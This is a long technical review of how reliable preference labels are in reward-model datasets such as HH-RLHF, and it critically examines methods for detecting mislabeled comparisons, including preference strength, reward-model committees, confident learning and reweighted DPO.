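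The validation labels avoid the memorization problem. The standard reward model's accuracy on them peaked at about 70%, so its scores contradicted roughly 30% of them. But even a perfect model would contradict 30% of labels if careful annotators split 70–30 on every comparison.

### The check against GPT-4

To test whether low preference strength indicates wrong labels, the team had GPT-4 label the validation comparisons as well. They sorted the comparisons by preference strength, divided them into groups of 500, and counted how often GPT-4 and the original annotator preferred the same response in each group.

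| Group of 500 validation comparisons | Share of labels that match GPT-4's | Labels that differ |
|---|---|---|
| Highest preference strength | 0.956 | 22 |
| Preference strength near zero | 0.544 | 228 |
| Lowest preference strength | 0.164 | 418 |

This is the best evidence in the study. The ten models had not trained on these labels, so memorization can't explain the pattern, and the differences are far too large to be chance. But the lowest group contains only about 3% of the validation set. When preference strength was near zero, GPT-4 agreed with the annotator a little more than half the time, so a slightly negative value gives almost no information about a label. Counting all negative values as errors mixes labels that GPT-4 mostly disagrees with and labels it agrees with about half the time.

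The strength of the check depends on how closely GPT-4 matches careful human judgment. Wang and colleagues report that GPT-4 agreed with their human annotators 91% of the time, and that the annotators agreed with one another 93% of the time. They give these figures when describing how they compared the finished assistants, so the figures may not apply to HH-RLHF. The 93% is also far above the 60–70% agreement they report for crowd workers, which suggests easier comparisons or unusually similar annotators.

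GPT-4 also had a somewhat different task from Anthropic's workers. It was instructed to pick the response that was both more helpful and more harmless, whereas the workers had judged helpfulness and harm in separate conversations. GPT-4's choice could therefore differ from that of a worker who had correctly picked the more helpful of two risky answers.

GPT-4 and the reward models may also have similar biases. In the example about studying for a test, the annotator chose "That's a tough one" over a paragraph of advice, and most people would probably call that label a mistake. In less obvious cases, a shared preference for thorough answers would make the scores match GPT-4's verdicts whether or not the annotator was wrong. The prompt told GPT-4 to ignore length, which may have reduced this problem. The authors concede that GPT-4's labels are imperfect and conclude only that preference strength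 measures data quality "to some extent". They also list the lack of clean human preference data and of new labels among their limitations.

### Training on one tenth of the labels at a time

The team also tested preference strength without GPT-4. They sorted the training set by preference strength, split it into ten equal parts and trained a new reward model on each part. The models trained on the two lowest tenths did worse than chance on the validation labels. Those trained on the next two tenths matched the labels about half the time, and the rest did clearly better than chance. The highest tenth did not give the best model, apparently because its comparisons were so easy that the model learned superficial patterns. That model's training loss fell quickly while its validation loss rose.

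Wang and colleagues flipped the labels on the 20% of comparisons with the lowest preference strength and trained again. The resulting models did about as well as models trained on normal data. The team concludes that preference strength identifies incorrect labels efficiently and that even these low-strength comparisons contain useful information.

The experiment shows that the labels in the lowest fifth consistently disagree with the rest of the dataset. If they were random, a model trained on them would score about 50%, and flipping them would not change that. But the result would look much the same if the lowest fifth contained no mistakes. If every comparison split careful people 70–30, sorting by preference strength would put many of the minority's labels at the bottom. A model trained only on those would learn the opposite of the majority's preferences and do worse than chance on validation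 labels, most of which follow the majority. Flipping them would turn them into majority labels and raise the score.

Verhoeven and colleagues found specific kinds of labels at risk of this. In PRISM, models that had not trained on a comparison tended to give its label a low probability when the chosen response was very short, sometimes a single word. Models also did worse when the annotator had preferred a refusal. Some of these labels are surely mistakes, but a short answer or a refusal is often the better response. For politically charged topics, where the preferred answer depends on the user's views, the probabilities were moderate whether or not the models had trained on the label.

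*Steerable Cultural Preference Optimization of Reward Models* (2026) interprets a negative margin in the opposite way. It describes a method for building reward models for cultural minorities. A reward model trained on general preferences first scores each comparison that members of the minority have labeled. The method discards comparisons where the scores agree with the label, because they reflect generic preferences, and keeps those where the scores disagree, as signs of a distinct minority preference. This typically leaves between a third and a half of the data. A developer who followed the Fudan method would be inclined to flip some of the labels that this method keeps.

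A better reward model might not remove such conflicts. In *WorldPM*, Wang, Lin and colleagues (2025), whose first author also led the Fudan study, trained models with up to 72 billion parameters on 15 million pairs of forum answers. Larger models and more data clearly improved results on tests with well-defined answers, but not consistently on tests of subjective preference. According to the researchers, this is because the models became more neutral about style as they grew, while some of the people and AI systems that produced the subjective labels preferred longer or richer answers.

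The Fudan papers don't really answer this objection. They acknowledge that evaluators can interpret the same situation differently, but they assume one underlying truth, so a minority taste can't count as valid.

### Preference strength as a soft label or a margin

Wang and colleagues used preference strength to change how a new reward model learns from each label. The simplest option is to flip the labels with the lowest preference strength. Although about a quarter of the values in HH-RLHF were negative, they flipped only the lowest 10% in their main experiments, and 5% for the summaries. They also warn that flipping helps only if the developer can identify wrong labels accurately.

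With an adaptive margin, the new model has to separate the two responses by more when preference strength $\hat\mu$ is high:

$$\text{loss} = -\log \sigma(r_{\text{chosen}} - r_{\text{rejected}} - \hat\mu)$$

Both papers print $\hat\mu$ outside the logarithm, where it would be a constant and have no effect on training, so it presumably belongs inside. If the chosen response already scores 2 points higher than the rejected one, the slope of the ordinary loss is 0.12, and the label has little further influence. With $\hat\mu = 2$ the slope is 0.5, and training keeps pushing the scores apart. A negative $\hat\mu$ weakens the push toward a suspect label but never reverses it, which fits the authors' remark that this method still learns from noisy data.

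Soft labels replace the recorded choice with a probability, $q = \sigma(\hat\mu)$. If p is the new model's probability for the chosen response, the loss is

$$\text{loss} = -\,q \log p - (1-q)\log(1-p)$$

The loss is lowest when p equals q, which happens when the new model's margin equals $\hat\mu$. For the singer's address q is 0.9999, for the running routine it is 0.5007, and for the study advice it is 0.003, which effectively flips the label. The recorded label drops out of the formula, so swapping the chosen and rejected responses would change the sign of $\hat\mu$ but not the loss. The new model thus learns to imitate the average of the ten old ones, including any error they share.

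*Command A* describes a more cautious use of similar ideas. Cohere also trained on soft labels and used several reward models to relabel about 4 million lower-quality comparisons. When the models' labels conflicted with human ones in its smaller, high-quality set, it moved those comparisons to the lower-quality stage rather than simply overruling people.

In the Fudan experiments, an ordinary reward model's validation accuracy peaked after about 4,500 steps, close to one full pass through the data, and then fell. Accuracy stayed stable in models trained with label flipping or soft labels, but the ordinary model at its peak predicted the original validation labels better than they did. The authors attribute this advantage to fitting noise, since it disappeared on labels that GPT-4 had cleaned. But random mistakes in the training data can't help a model predict other people's labels, so the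 ordinary model must have learned something systematic about how these annotators choose, such as a common mistake or a taste that GPT-4 doesn't share.

#### Results after reinforcement learning

The team then trained assistants with each reward model and had GPT-4 Turbo compare their responses with those of an assistant trained with the ordinary reward model. Each cell of the table gives wins, ties and losses on 100 prompts.

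| Change to reward model training | Harmlessness | Helpfulness | Reddit summaries | News summaries |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adaptive margin | 22–72–6 | 21–58–21 | 65–10–25 | 49–15–36 |
| Flipping | 66–24–10 | 20–60–20 | 53–5–42 | 53–12–35 |
| Flipping and adaptive margin | 59–35–6 | 28–56–16 | 67–8–25 | 52–14–34 |
| Soft labels | 69–24–7 | 24–60–16 | 64–8–28 | 61–5–34 |

Flipping and soft labels made a large difference to harmlessness but little or none to helpfulness, where every gap could be due to chance. Wang and colleagues suggest that labels on harmful prompts were especially noisy, and that learning to be helpful may conflict with learning to be harmless. If the second suggestion is right, some of the gain may have come from favoring caution over helpfulness rather than from correcting wrong labels. On Reddit summaries, the adaptive margin worked better than flipping, which they attribute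 to that dataset's cleaner labels.

The gains were modest on two general benchmarks. The score on MT-bench, a set of open-ended questions, rose from 5.82 to between 6.11 and 6.32. On Arena-Hard, a set of difficult user requests, the new assistants won 52–55% of comparisons with the ordinary one, but their answers were 5–14% longer, which may have helped them.

GPT-4 models judged both the labels and the finished assistants, so any bias they share with the reward models could make the method look better in both evaluations. The team also left out the usual penalty for drifting away from the starting model, to show the effect of each reward model more clearly. Without it, the HH-RLHF assistant trained with the ordinary reward model drifted quickly and erratically late in training. Developers normally keep the penalty, and the ordinary reward model might have lost by less with it.

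## A committee of outside reward models checked by new human annotators

Reward models trained on a dataset can learn its systematic mistakes, and a GPT-4 check on those models may share their biases. In October 2024, researchers at the University of Wisconsin–Madison tried to avoid both problems in *How Reliable Is Human Feedback For Aligning Large Language Models?* by having eight highly ranked public reward models vote on the labels in HH-RLHF, then asking people to judge a sample again. They later reworked the study into a position paper, *Challenges and Future Directions of Data-Centric AI Alignment* (Yeh, Wang and colleagues, 2025), which keeps the analysis of why labels are unreliable and cites the earlier paper for the committee.

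A model votes for a label if its margin is positive. The method needs no training. Most of the eight models could score all of HH-RLHF within five hours on a single GPU, and the largest, Starling-RM-34B, took 20 hours.

| Models that voted for the label | Share of labels | Approximate number |
|---|---|---|
| None | 7.1% | 12,000 |
| One to three | 18.7% | 32,000 |
| Four to seven | 37.2% | 63,000 |
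| All eight | 37.1% | 63,000 |

About 26% of the labels got fewer than half the votes, close to the 25% with negative preference strength in the Fudan study. The two methods may not flag the same labels, however.

### How much eight votes are worth

If the votes were independent, unanimous results would be rare. If each model matched each label with probability 0.7, all eight would support a label 5.8% of the time and all eight would oppose it 0.007% of the time, or for about 11 labels in the dataset. The actual committee unanimously opposed about 12,000. Some comparisons are easy enough that any decent model ranks the two responses the same way, but a shared bias would also produce unanimous votes.

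The committee is also less independent than it sounds. The listed training data includes HH-RLHF for five of the eight models and UltraFeedback, which was labeled by GPT-4 instead of people, for six. At least two models started from the same language model, Mistral-7B-Instruct-v0.2. The five trained on HH-RLHF can't have memorized the labels they were judging, or every label would have at least five votes. Still, their training makes eight votes weaker evidence that a label is right and, if anything, makes zero votes stronger evidence that it is wrong. The five may also have learned the systematic mistakes that an outside committee is supposed to avoid. For a later paper on the subject, *Clean First, Align Later*, two of the researchers chose six new models that they describe as "non-contaminated".

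Liu, Yi and colleagues (2024) provide some evidence on how often one committee member gets a comparison wrong. In *Elephant in the Room*, they cleaned HH-RLHF by having GPT-4 judge each comparison four times and keeping those where it picked the same response at least three times. They also dropped comparisons with a toxic chosen response, an empty response or two identical responses. Starling-34B, apparently the committee's largest member, was 74% to 80% accurate on the five cleaned test sets.

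Suppose each of the eight models is wrong 20% of the time. If their errors were independent, they would all be wrong on less than one comparison in the whole dataset, so practically every label that none of them agreed with would be a mistake. If their errors had a correlation of 0.5, the committee would be equivalent to 1.8 independent models by Afrin and Shihab's formula, and we could no longer conclude that practically all of those labels are mistakes. Nobody has measured the correlation between these eight models' errors.

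The reward models on the committee might share a bias toward a certain style. *One Bias After Another* (2026) reports that reward models' scores correlate with how closely a response resembles the output of particular language models, including those in the Llama, Qwen and Gemma families. These families are heavily represented in popular preference datasets, so reward models may be rewarding a familiar style instead of quality. The HH-RLHF responses come from much older Anthropic models, which often replied to a question with more questions. If current reward models all favor direct answers, they could reject the label of an annotator who preferred a response that asked questions.

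Mixing model families reduces such biases but doesn't remove them, at least among language models that act as judges. In *Self-Preference Bias in Rubric-Based Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026), models from five families graded answers against lists of requirements. On programming tasks, a majority vote significantly reduced favoritism toward a model's own answers for four of the five. On a test of instruction following, most of the reductions for individual models were not significant. Some favoritism remained after the vote, partly because several judges had marked the same unmet requirements as met.

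To use fewer human labels, researchers often send people only the comparisons on which a committee disagrees, a method called query by committee. Afrin and Shihab point out that this can't reveal errors on which the whole committee agrees. The Wisconsin team also sent people comparisons with unanimous votes, which gave the team a chance to find such errors.

### The human check

The team took 40 comparisons from each of the four groups and had three annotators each judge all 160, which gave 480 annotations. Annotators could prefer one response or, unlike the original workers, answer that both were good or that both were bad.

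Yeh and colleagues conclude that a committee's opposition to a label can reveal human mistakes. Their evidence supports reward scores more strongly than agreement with GPT-4 does, because the new judgments came from people. But their 64% figure for mislabeling is only the share of labels with no votes from the committee that most of the new annotators also opposed. It doesn't estimate how many of the other 93% of labels, which got at least one vote, are wrong. If it holds for every label without a vote, it can support a claim that at most about 4.5% of HH-RLHF is mislabeled in this way (0.64 × 7.1%).

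The sample is too small for precise estimates. Even if the 64% were based on all 40 comparisons in the group, sampling error would leave a range of about 49% to 77%. A result of 50% in one group has a margin of error of about 15 percentage points, and two groups have to differ by about 22 points before chance is an unlikely explanation. The check can show a broad contrast between labels with no votes and labels with eight, but it can't reliably distinguish neighboring groups.

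Taking equal numbers from each group was sensible for comparing the groups, but it overrepresents suspicious labels. Labels without votes make up 25% of the sample and 7.1% of the dataset. Suppose, for illustration, that the new annotators opposed 50%, 25%, 10% and 5% of the labels in the four groups, starting with the labels that got no votes. They would have opposed 22.5% of the sample. Weighting each group by its share of the dataset gives 14%:

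$$0.071 \times 50\% + 0.187 \times 25\% + 0.372 \times 10\% + 0.371 \times 5\% \approx 14\%$$

### Six sources of unreliability

The team then looked for reasons why labels in HH-RLHF are unreliable, and settled on six.

Some labels are plain mistakes. In one conversation about dating, the user calls board games a great idea and asks for other recommendations. The rejected response answers the request by suggesting dancing, hiking and cooking together, while the chosen one offers to create a customized game.

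Other labels that the team attributes to mistakes are less clear. In a conversation about tying someone up, the user asks whether kicking the captive would make him fight less. The chosen response rambles about aliens and spaceships, and the rejected one is a short warning that the kick would probably provoke him. The team prefers the rejected response because it is more concise, discourages fighting and isn't made up. But the original worker may have been judging only harm. Chehbouni, Colaço Carr and colleagues (2024), in *Beyond the Safety Bundle*, an audit of HH-RLHF, explain that workers in the harmlessness conversations had to consider only which response was more harmful. By that standard, choosing the useless reply about aliens is defensible.

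Subjective questions are another source of disagreement, especially when annotators know nothing about the user. In one example, a user asks for more things to do in San Diego. The chosen response suggests Legoland and the zoo, and the rejected one suggests shopping and craft beer. The assistant had already recommended the zoo, so the choice isn't purely a matter of taste, although the team treats it as one. Whether a label looks like a mistake or a difference of taste depends on how closely someone reads the conversation.

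Annotators can also apply different criteria. In one example, a user says thanks for a pizza recipe. One response wishes them a good pizza and the other offers more recipes, so the choice depends on whether the annotator values brevity or engagement.

Annotators can also disagree because they apply the same criterion with different thresholds. For a question about when Black Friday sales start, one response was that it depends on the business, and the other was that they generally don't start until November. Some of the new annotators marked both responses as good and others marked both as bad. These annotators count as disagreeing, although none of them preferred either response. Adding the "both good" and "both bad" options created a kind of disagreement that a choice between the two responses can't produce.

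The last two sources are pairs in which both responses are harmful and pairs in which both are wrong or irrelevant. In an example of the first, a user asks whether to rob a neighbor's house late at night, and neither response discourages the robbery. In an example of the second, a user explains the joke about why six was afraid of seven, and neither response shows any understanding of the pun on "ate".

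In the position paper, Yeh and colleagues report how often each source accounted for comparisons on which the new annotators agreed poorly and for those on which they agreed that both responses were bad.

| Source | Poor agreement | Both responses bad |
|---|---|---|
| Mistake in the label | 2% | 0% |
| Subjective question | 28% | 0% |
| Different criteria | 29% | 25% |
| Different thresholds | 37% | 0% |
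| Harmful suggestions in both | 0% | 39% |
| Wrong or irrelevant content in both | 4% | 36% |

Differences in taste and standards account for 94% of the cases with poor agreement, and mistakes for only 2%. This is partly because of how the team defines a mistake. It counts a label as a mistake when its annotators can argue that the rejected response was clearly better, and annotators usually agree in such cases, so few mistakes end up among the cases with poor agreement.

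All six sources concern the people, the prompts or the responses, and none is a mistaken reward model. If the committee unanimously rejects a label because all its models overrate confident answers, and the new annotators are split, the scheme would probably attribute the conflict to subjectivity or different criteria. The committee's error would then go unrecorded.

### Choosing between two bad responses

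Pairs of bad responses are a large part of the harmlessness data. Chehbouni and colleagues read 4,200 of its roughly 42,000 chosen responses and sorted them by whether they were acceptable in their own right:

- 43.7% were harmful, for instance because they answered a dangerous question or insulted a minority.
- 44.5% were unhelpful, such as nonsense, a repetition of the question or a request for more information.
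- 11.8% were acceptable, meaning that the assistant refused or explained why the subject was harmful.

If the workers followed their instructions, the alternative to each harmful response they chose was at least as harmful. The auditors complained that people who use the dataset treat "less harmful" as if it meant "harmless", but they didn't dispute the workers' choices.

Yeh and colleagues go further and argue that, without an option to reject both responses, the original workers had to choose at random or on trivial details. This doesn't fit all of their own examples. When a user asks for the materials for a pipe bomb, the chosen response is an odd remark about natural products and tar, while the rejected one lists several parts and tools. Neither refuses, but a worker looking for the more harmful response had a good reason to pick the list. Anthropic had also dropped the weakest preferences,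 which may have removed some of the arbitrary choices. A label can therefore be reliable, in the sense that most people would give it again, even when both responses are bad.

Like the original workers, each reward model in the committee has to vote for one response, even if its two scores differ by 0.01 and both responses are terrible. The raw scores wouldn't solve this limitation, because they aren't comparable across prompts.

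Removing these pairs before training can still make sense. Developers who use DPO usually start by training the model to imitate the chosen responses, as Chehbouni and colleagues did in their experiments. The model is then trained to copy a harmful response that the worker had only judged less harmful than the other. Removing the pair can therefore improve the assistant even if the label was correct, so such an improvement is poor evidence about label reliability. For future datasets, the Wisconsin team recommends letting annotators mark both responses as good or both as bad.

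### Source-aware cleaning

The team used this analysis to design a method called source-aware cleaning. It flips labels that no model voted for, removes harmlessness comparisons whose labels got one to three votes, and keeps helpfulness comparisons whose labels got the same number. It leaves all other labels unchanged. This makes sense if labels with no votes are mostly mistakes, harmlessness labels with one to three votes often come from two bad responses, and helpfulness labels with one to three votes often reflect taste. The human check somewhat supports the first assumption. The evidence for the other two comes from dividing an already small sample further.

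The harmlessness data makes up about 27% of HH-RLHF. If weakly supported labels were equally common in both parts, the method would flip 7% of the dataset, remove 5% and leave 88% unchanged.

The researchers trained one model with DPO on the cleaned data and another on the original data. On 100 prompts, GPT-4o judged the first model's response to be better or equally good 77% of the time. Given sampling error, the true rate could be anywhere from about 68% to 84%. But a win-or-tie rate above 50% doesn't by itself mean one model is better. Two equally good models could have 23 wins, 54 ties and 23 losses, which also gives a rate of 77%. The evaluation prompt also asked GPT-4o to rate the level of detail, which may favor longer responses.

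The study also reports an accuracy of 83% after training on the cleaned data, compared with 72% after training on the original. These figures aren't comparable, because each model was tested on its own version of the test set, and cleaning makes a test set easier for any model that ranks responses like the committee. Take such a model with an accuracy of 72% on the original labels. It contradicts the 7.1% of labels that get no votes, so flipping them raises its accuracy to 79.1%. Suppose it also matches a quarter of the weakly supported harmlessness labels, which make up 5% of the data. Removing those raises its accuracy to

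$$\frac{79.1 - 0.25 \times 5}{95} \approx 82\%$$

The model itself hasn't changed at all. Nearly the whole reported gain could come from the change in the test set.

A further experiment compared all the cleaning methods using a single reward model, URM-LLaMa-3.1-8B, another from the same public leaderboard. It scored the responses of models trained on differently cleaned data. Training on the original labels gave an average score of 5.30, and source-aware cleaning gave 7.32. The table shows the scores for simpler rules.

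| Which labels count as suspect | Removed | Flipped |
|---|---|---|
| No votes from the committee | 5.49 | 6.00 |
| Three votes or fewer | 7.14 | 7.40 |
| Contradicted by one public reward model | 7.22 | 6.96 |
| Contradicted by GPT-4o | 6.53 | 5.86 |
| Contradicted by a reward model trained on HH-RLHF | 5.80 | 5.41 |

The public models did much better here than a reward model trained on the same labels. But the committee had little advantage over its best single member, which scored 7.22 when the researchers removed the labels it contradicted. They chose that member because it agreed with the HH-RLHF labels most often, which is a slightly odd way to choose a model meant to find wrong labels.

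Most of the committee's gain came from labels with one to three votes. Flipping only the labels with no votes gave 6.00, while flipping both groups gave 7.40. That is 0.08 more than source-aware cleaning, which is probably too small a difference to matter. Still, if many weakly supported helpfulness labels reflect real tastes, flipping all of them should do some damage, and the scores show no damage.

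One explanation is that most of those labels are wrong. Another is that the evaluation can't detect harm from the cleaning. The evaluator, URM-LLaMa-3.1-8B, is also a highly ranked reward model. If its preferences resemble the committee's, it will give higher scores to an assistant trained to match them, whether the cleaning corrected mistakes or overruled a minority. A gain on HH-RLHF also may not carry over to other data. In *Clean First, Align Later*, flipping the labels that the new committee unanimously rejected raised the average reward on HH-RLHF but lowered it on three other datasets.

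## Estimates of the share of wrong labels in five datasets

Margins and committee votes both suggest that reward models disagree with about a quarter of the labels in HH-RLHF. In *Optimal Transport for LLM Reward Modeling from Noisy Preference*, Pan, Yang and colleagues estimated that 39% of the labels were suspect. They ran Cleanlab, an open-source tool for finding label errors, on five datasets for training reward models.

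| Dataset | Who labeled it | Labels checked | Labels flagged | Share flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SHP | People | 355,456 | 169,809 | 47.8% |
| HH-RLHF | People | 321,600 | 125,334 | 39.0% |
| UltraFeedback | AI | 97,816 | 5,957 | 6.1% |
| HelpSteer | People | 28,264 | 1,013 | 3.6% |
| PKU-SafeRLHF | People and AI | 118,251 | 1,702 | 1.4% |

SHP contains comparisons derived from votes on Reddit comments. UltraFeedback contains GPT-4's ratings of responses, and HelpSteer contains human ratings. The paper calls the last column an estimated noise ratio and describes the highest values as severe corruption.

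### How confident learning works

Cleanlab uses confident learning, a method for classification data that Northcutt, Jiang and Chuang set out in *Confident Learning* (2019). It has four steps:

1. Predict every label with a model that did not train on it, usually through cross-validation.
2. Set a threshold for each class. The threshold for "good" is the average probability of "good" that the model gives to the examples labeled good.
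3. Count the confident contradictions. An example labeled good counts as really bad if its probability of "bad" reaches the threshold for "bad". Examples that reach neither threshold don't count.
4. Scale the counts up to the full number of labels in each class. The share of contradictions is then the estimated error rate.

Suppose ten responses have these predictions:

| Label | Predicted probability of "good" |
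|---|---|
| Good | 0.9, 0.9, 0.8, 0.6, 0.3 |
| Bad | 0.8, 0.6, 0.3, 0.2, 0.1 |

The threshold for "good" is 0.70, the average of the first row. The threshold for "bad" is 0.60, the average of the probabilities of "bad" in the second row (0.2, 0.4, 0.7, 0.8 and 0.9). The method flags the label of the last response in the first row because its probability of being bad is 0.7, which is above 0.60. It also flags the label of the first response in the second row, whose probability of being good is 0.8, which is above 0.70. The two responses with a 0.6 probability of being good reach neither threshold.

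Each class now has three confirmed labels and one contradicted label. Scaling from four labels to five gives 1.25 errors per class, so the estimated error rate is 25%. Pan and colleagues instead report the number of flagged labels divided by the total. The method flagged two of the ten labels here, so that figure would be 20%.

A simpler rule that flagged every label with a probability below one half would also have flagged the bad-labeled response at 0.6. The thresholds make the method more cautious. They also correct for a model's overconfidence about one class, which raises that class's threshold.

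Confident learning assumes that every example has one true label, and that the chance of a wrong label depends only on what the true label is. For example, Northcutt and colleagues note that people are more likely to mislabel a photograph of a leopard as a jaguar than as a bathtub. For preference labels, the second assumption means that annotators make mistakes as often on obvious comparisons as on close ones. Pan and colleagues argue that this is wrong for preference data, because complex or ambiguous prompts produce more disagreement, but their audit uses a tool based on that assumption.

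### Why the figure for HH-RLHF is so high

The researchers almost certainly labeled each response in HH-RLHF good or bad separately. They define a sample as a prompt with one response, and their count of 321,600 samples is exactly twice the 160,800 comparisons in the dataset's training set. They name Cleanlab in the appendix but don't give its settings or explain how they turned comparisons into labels for single responses. The obvious way is to label every chosen response good and every rejected one bad.

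Applying confident learning to individual responses would flag many labels even if every comparison were labeled correctly. Suppose one comparison is between responses of quality 2 and 3 on a ten-point scale, and another is between responses of quality 7 and 8. The annotators correctly choose the 3 and the 8, so the 3 is labeled good and the 7 is labeled bad. Better responses win more often across a large dataset, so a model that is given one response at a time will predict the opposite for both. Confident learning may therefore flag two of the four correct labels.

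If a single response gave no clue to whether it had won, the predictions would be unrelated to the labels. With equally common classes, both thresholds would then be about 0.5, and the method would flag about half of the labels. The 47.8% for SHP is close to this, and may mean only that you can't tell from a Reddit comment by itself whether it got more votes than another comment.

A reward model's validation accuracy is also direct evidence that 39% can't be the rate of random mistakes in HH-RLHF's comparisons. If annotators had recorded the wrong response at random 39% of the time, no model could match more than 61% of new labels on average. But the ordinary reward model that Wang and colleagues trained matched about 70% of the labels in its validation set.

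The number of flagged responses doesn't determine the number of suspect comparisons. The share of suspect comparisons could range from 39%, if both responses were flagged in every affected comparison, to 78%, if no comparison had more than one flag.

The three datasets with ratings for individual responses have much lower rates of wrong labels, between 1% and 6%. In its experiments, the paper divides these ratings into high and low, and the audit presumably did the same. A response's label then doesn't depend on which other response it appeared with. But this division also hides some mistakes, because if GPT-4 wrongly rates one response 8 and a better one 7, both may fall in the high group.

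Other results for UltraFeedback fit this explanation. *PLC-DPO* (2026) checked the labels of 8,000 UltraFeedback comparisons against the scores of an independent reward model and found disagreement on 22.9%, almost four times the 6.1% that Cleanlab flagged. For HH-RLHF, Cleanlab's figure is the higher one, at 39% compared with about 25% from reward models, so one can't correct for the difference between the two approaches with a constant factor.

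Even similar methods can give different rates on the same data. *RLTHF* (2025) reports that a reward model contradicted 25% of the labels in HH-RLHF and 20% of those in OpenAI's Reddit summaries, where Wang and colleagues had found about 15%. *RLTHF* treated these labels as wrong, not just suspect, by flipping them and using the result as ground truth in all its experiments.

### What the percentages measure

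The audit's percentages measure how often a model confidently disagrees with the labels. They can be called error rates only if every example has a true label, which is not the case when people's tastes differ.

Suppose every comparison in a dataset splits careful people 70–30, nobody makes a mistake, and a model predicts these shares perfectly. Assume also that the more popular response is equally likely to come first or second. Among the labels for the first response, the model gives that response a probability of 0.7 in 70% of cases and 0.3 in the other 30%. The threshold is therefore

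$$0.7 \times 0.7 + 0.3 \times 0.3 = 0.58$$

For each minority label, the other response has a probability of 0.7, which is above the threshold. Confident learning would therefore flag all of these labels and estimate an error rate of 30%, when the true rate is zero.

A low percentage doesn't guarantee good labels, because a model trained on GPT-4's ratings also learns any consistent bias in them. The 6.1% for UltraFeedback therefore suggests that GPT-4's ratings are fairly predictable, not that they are right. The 1.4% for PKU-SafeRLHF may not concern preferences, since the paper's experiments use that dataset's ratings of harm severity.

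Confident learning can also miss labels that people consider wrong, even when the examples have right answers. *Understanding Intrinsic Robustness Using Label Uncertainty* (2021) tested it on CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs of animals and vehicles, and found that the errors it identified were a poor match for those that people recognized.

Pan and colleagues use Cleanlab's estimated error rate in SelectiveRM, their method for training reward models. SelectiveRM matches labels to the model's predictions for responses with similar meanings. A match gets a higher penalty if the responses are less alike or if the label and the prediction differ. Training uses only the matches with the lowest penalties, up to a set share of the data. They set that share to one minus the estimated error rate. For HH-RLHF this would mean ignoring 39% of the labels, many of them probably correct.

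They tested SelectiveRM only on the three datasets with low estimated rates of wrong labels, and took the low rates as evidence that the original labels could serve as ground truth. With 20% of training labels flipped, the average squared error on HelpSteer was 0.083 with ordinary training, 0.066 with the best of the other methods and 0.063 with SelectiveRM. These results measure the trained model's error, but the paper doesn't report how many of the flipped labels SelectiveRM ignored.

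### Tests with planted errors

To measure how well a method finds wrong labels, researchers can flip a known share of labels and check which ones it flags. Two numbers summarize the result:

$$\text{recall} = \frac{\text{flipped labels flagged}}{\text{all flipped labels}} \qquad \text{precision} = \frac{\text{flipped labels flagged}}{\text{all labels flagged}}$$

Precision and recall are both necessary, since a method has perfect recall if it flags every label and may have perfect precision if it flags only the most suspicious one.

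Luo and colleagues ran such tests on RW-DPO, a version of DPO that gives each label a reliability weight between 0 and 1. A label keeps a weight of 1 if the model's scores match it or only mildly contradict it. The weight falls as the contradiction grows, and any label with a weight below 1 counts as flagged.

Cho, Kim and Kim (2026), in *Learning Where It Matters*, tested a different measure. They shifted the model's parameters slightly in the direction that most reduces the average margin of a batch of comparisons, then gave less weight to the labels whose own margins fell the most. One can treat the fifth of the labels with the lowest weights as flagged, though they don't present the method as an error detector.

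| Test | Labels flipped | Recall | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Luo and colleagues, simulated data, flips only on clear comparisons | 5–10% | 95% | 91% |
| Luo and colleagues, language model, random flips | 10–30% | 30–31% | 24–50% |
| Cho and colleagues, language model, random flips | 20% | 30% | 30% |

The simulation was about as favorable to the method as possible, because the true preferences had exactly the mathematical form the method assumes and the flips affected only comparisons with a true margin of at least 3.5. At such margins, at least 97% of people would prefer the same response. A simple method that discards the worst-fitting labels did just as well, with 94% recall and 95% precision.

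The language model experiment used 19,852 comparisons from UltraFeedback and a model with 1.5 billion parameters. RW-DPO missed about 70% of the flipped labels. Its precision rose with the share of flips mainly because there were more to find. In 1,000 comparisons with 100 flips, it would find about 30 and wrongly flag about 100 other labels. With 300 flips, it would find about 90 and wrongly flag about 90. The flags are more accurate than picking labels at random, which would give a precision of 10% in the first case and 30% in the second, but they are not accurate enough to justify reversing every flagged label. Luo and colleagues therefore chose settings that reduce the weight of suspect labels instead of reversing them.

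The precision figures are probably somewhat too low. They are calculated as if every original UltraFeedback label were correct, so flagging a label that GPT-4 got wrong counts as a false alarm.

The timing of the check can also matter. With 20% of labels flipped, *PLC-DPO* reports that its measure ranked a flipped label as more suspicious than an untouched one 73% of the time (chance is 50%). But when Luo and colleagues applied the same method's formula to a fully trained model, it corrected flipped and untouched labels about equally. The 73% comes from scores accumulated during training, whereas a fully trained model may already have fitted many of the flipped labels.

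Flipped labels also change the scores that researchers use to find them. In *Aligning to Illusions* (2026), randomly swapping 16% of the labels in HH-RLHF halved a small reward model's average margin, while a larger model's margin halved at 33%. A cutoff chosen at one error rate may therefore work badly at another. When half the labels were swapped, leaving no information about preferences, a model's scores still tended to follow response length.

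### Errors that depend on the comparison

Random flips are easier to find than most real errors because they affect clear comparisons as often as close ones. Suppose a dataset has 500 clear comparisons and 500 close ones, and annotators recorded the wrong response in 100 of the 1,000. The model gives a wrong label a probability of 0.05 on clear comparisons and 0.4 on close ones, and a researcher flags every label below 0.1. The researcher finds 50 of the errors if they are split evenly between the two groups, but only 10 if 90 of them are on close comparisons.

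Raising the cutoff above 0.4 would catch more errors on close comparisons. But if careful people split 60–40 on these, it would also flag about four in ten of the correct labels there. *RLTHF* describes this problem in HH-RLHF and the Reddit summaries, where wrong labels were mixed with hard-to-judge comparisons.

*Scalable Valuation of Human Feedback through Provably Robust Model Alignment* (Fujisawa, Adachi and Osborne, 2025) estimates the share of flipped labels and identifies which labels are flipped, without any clean data for comparison. The method assumes that a good model gives flipped labels a probability close to zero. This is reasonable for slips on obvious comparisons, but when people split 70–30 on a comparison, even a perfect model would give a flipped majority label a probability of 0.3.

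Wrong labels can also share a bias, such as favoring short answers. Cho and colleagues flipped labels in HH-RLHF according to response length and trained models on them. Once they had flipped 20% of the labels, a version of DPO designed to withstand noisy labels did worse than ordinary DPO. Researchers may still find such errors if they know which bias to look for. *Understanding Impact of Human Feedback via Influence Functions* (2025) estimates how each training label affects a reward model's performance on chosen validation examples. After planting biased labels, the researchers reversed the labels they estimated to be most harmful. Accuracy rose by up to 14% on examples that favored concise answers and up to 16% on examples that favored less flattering ones.

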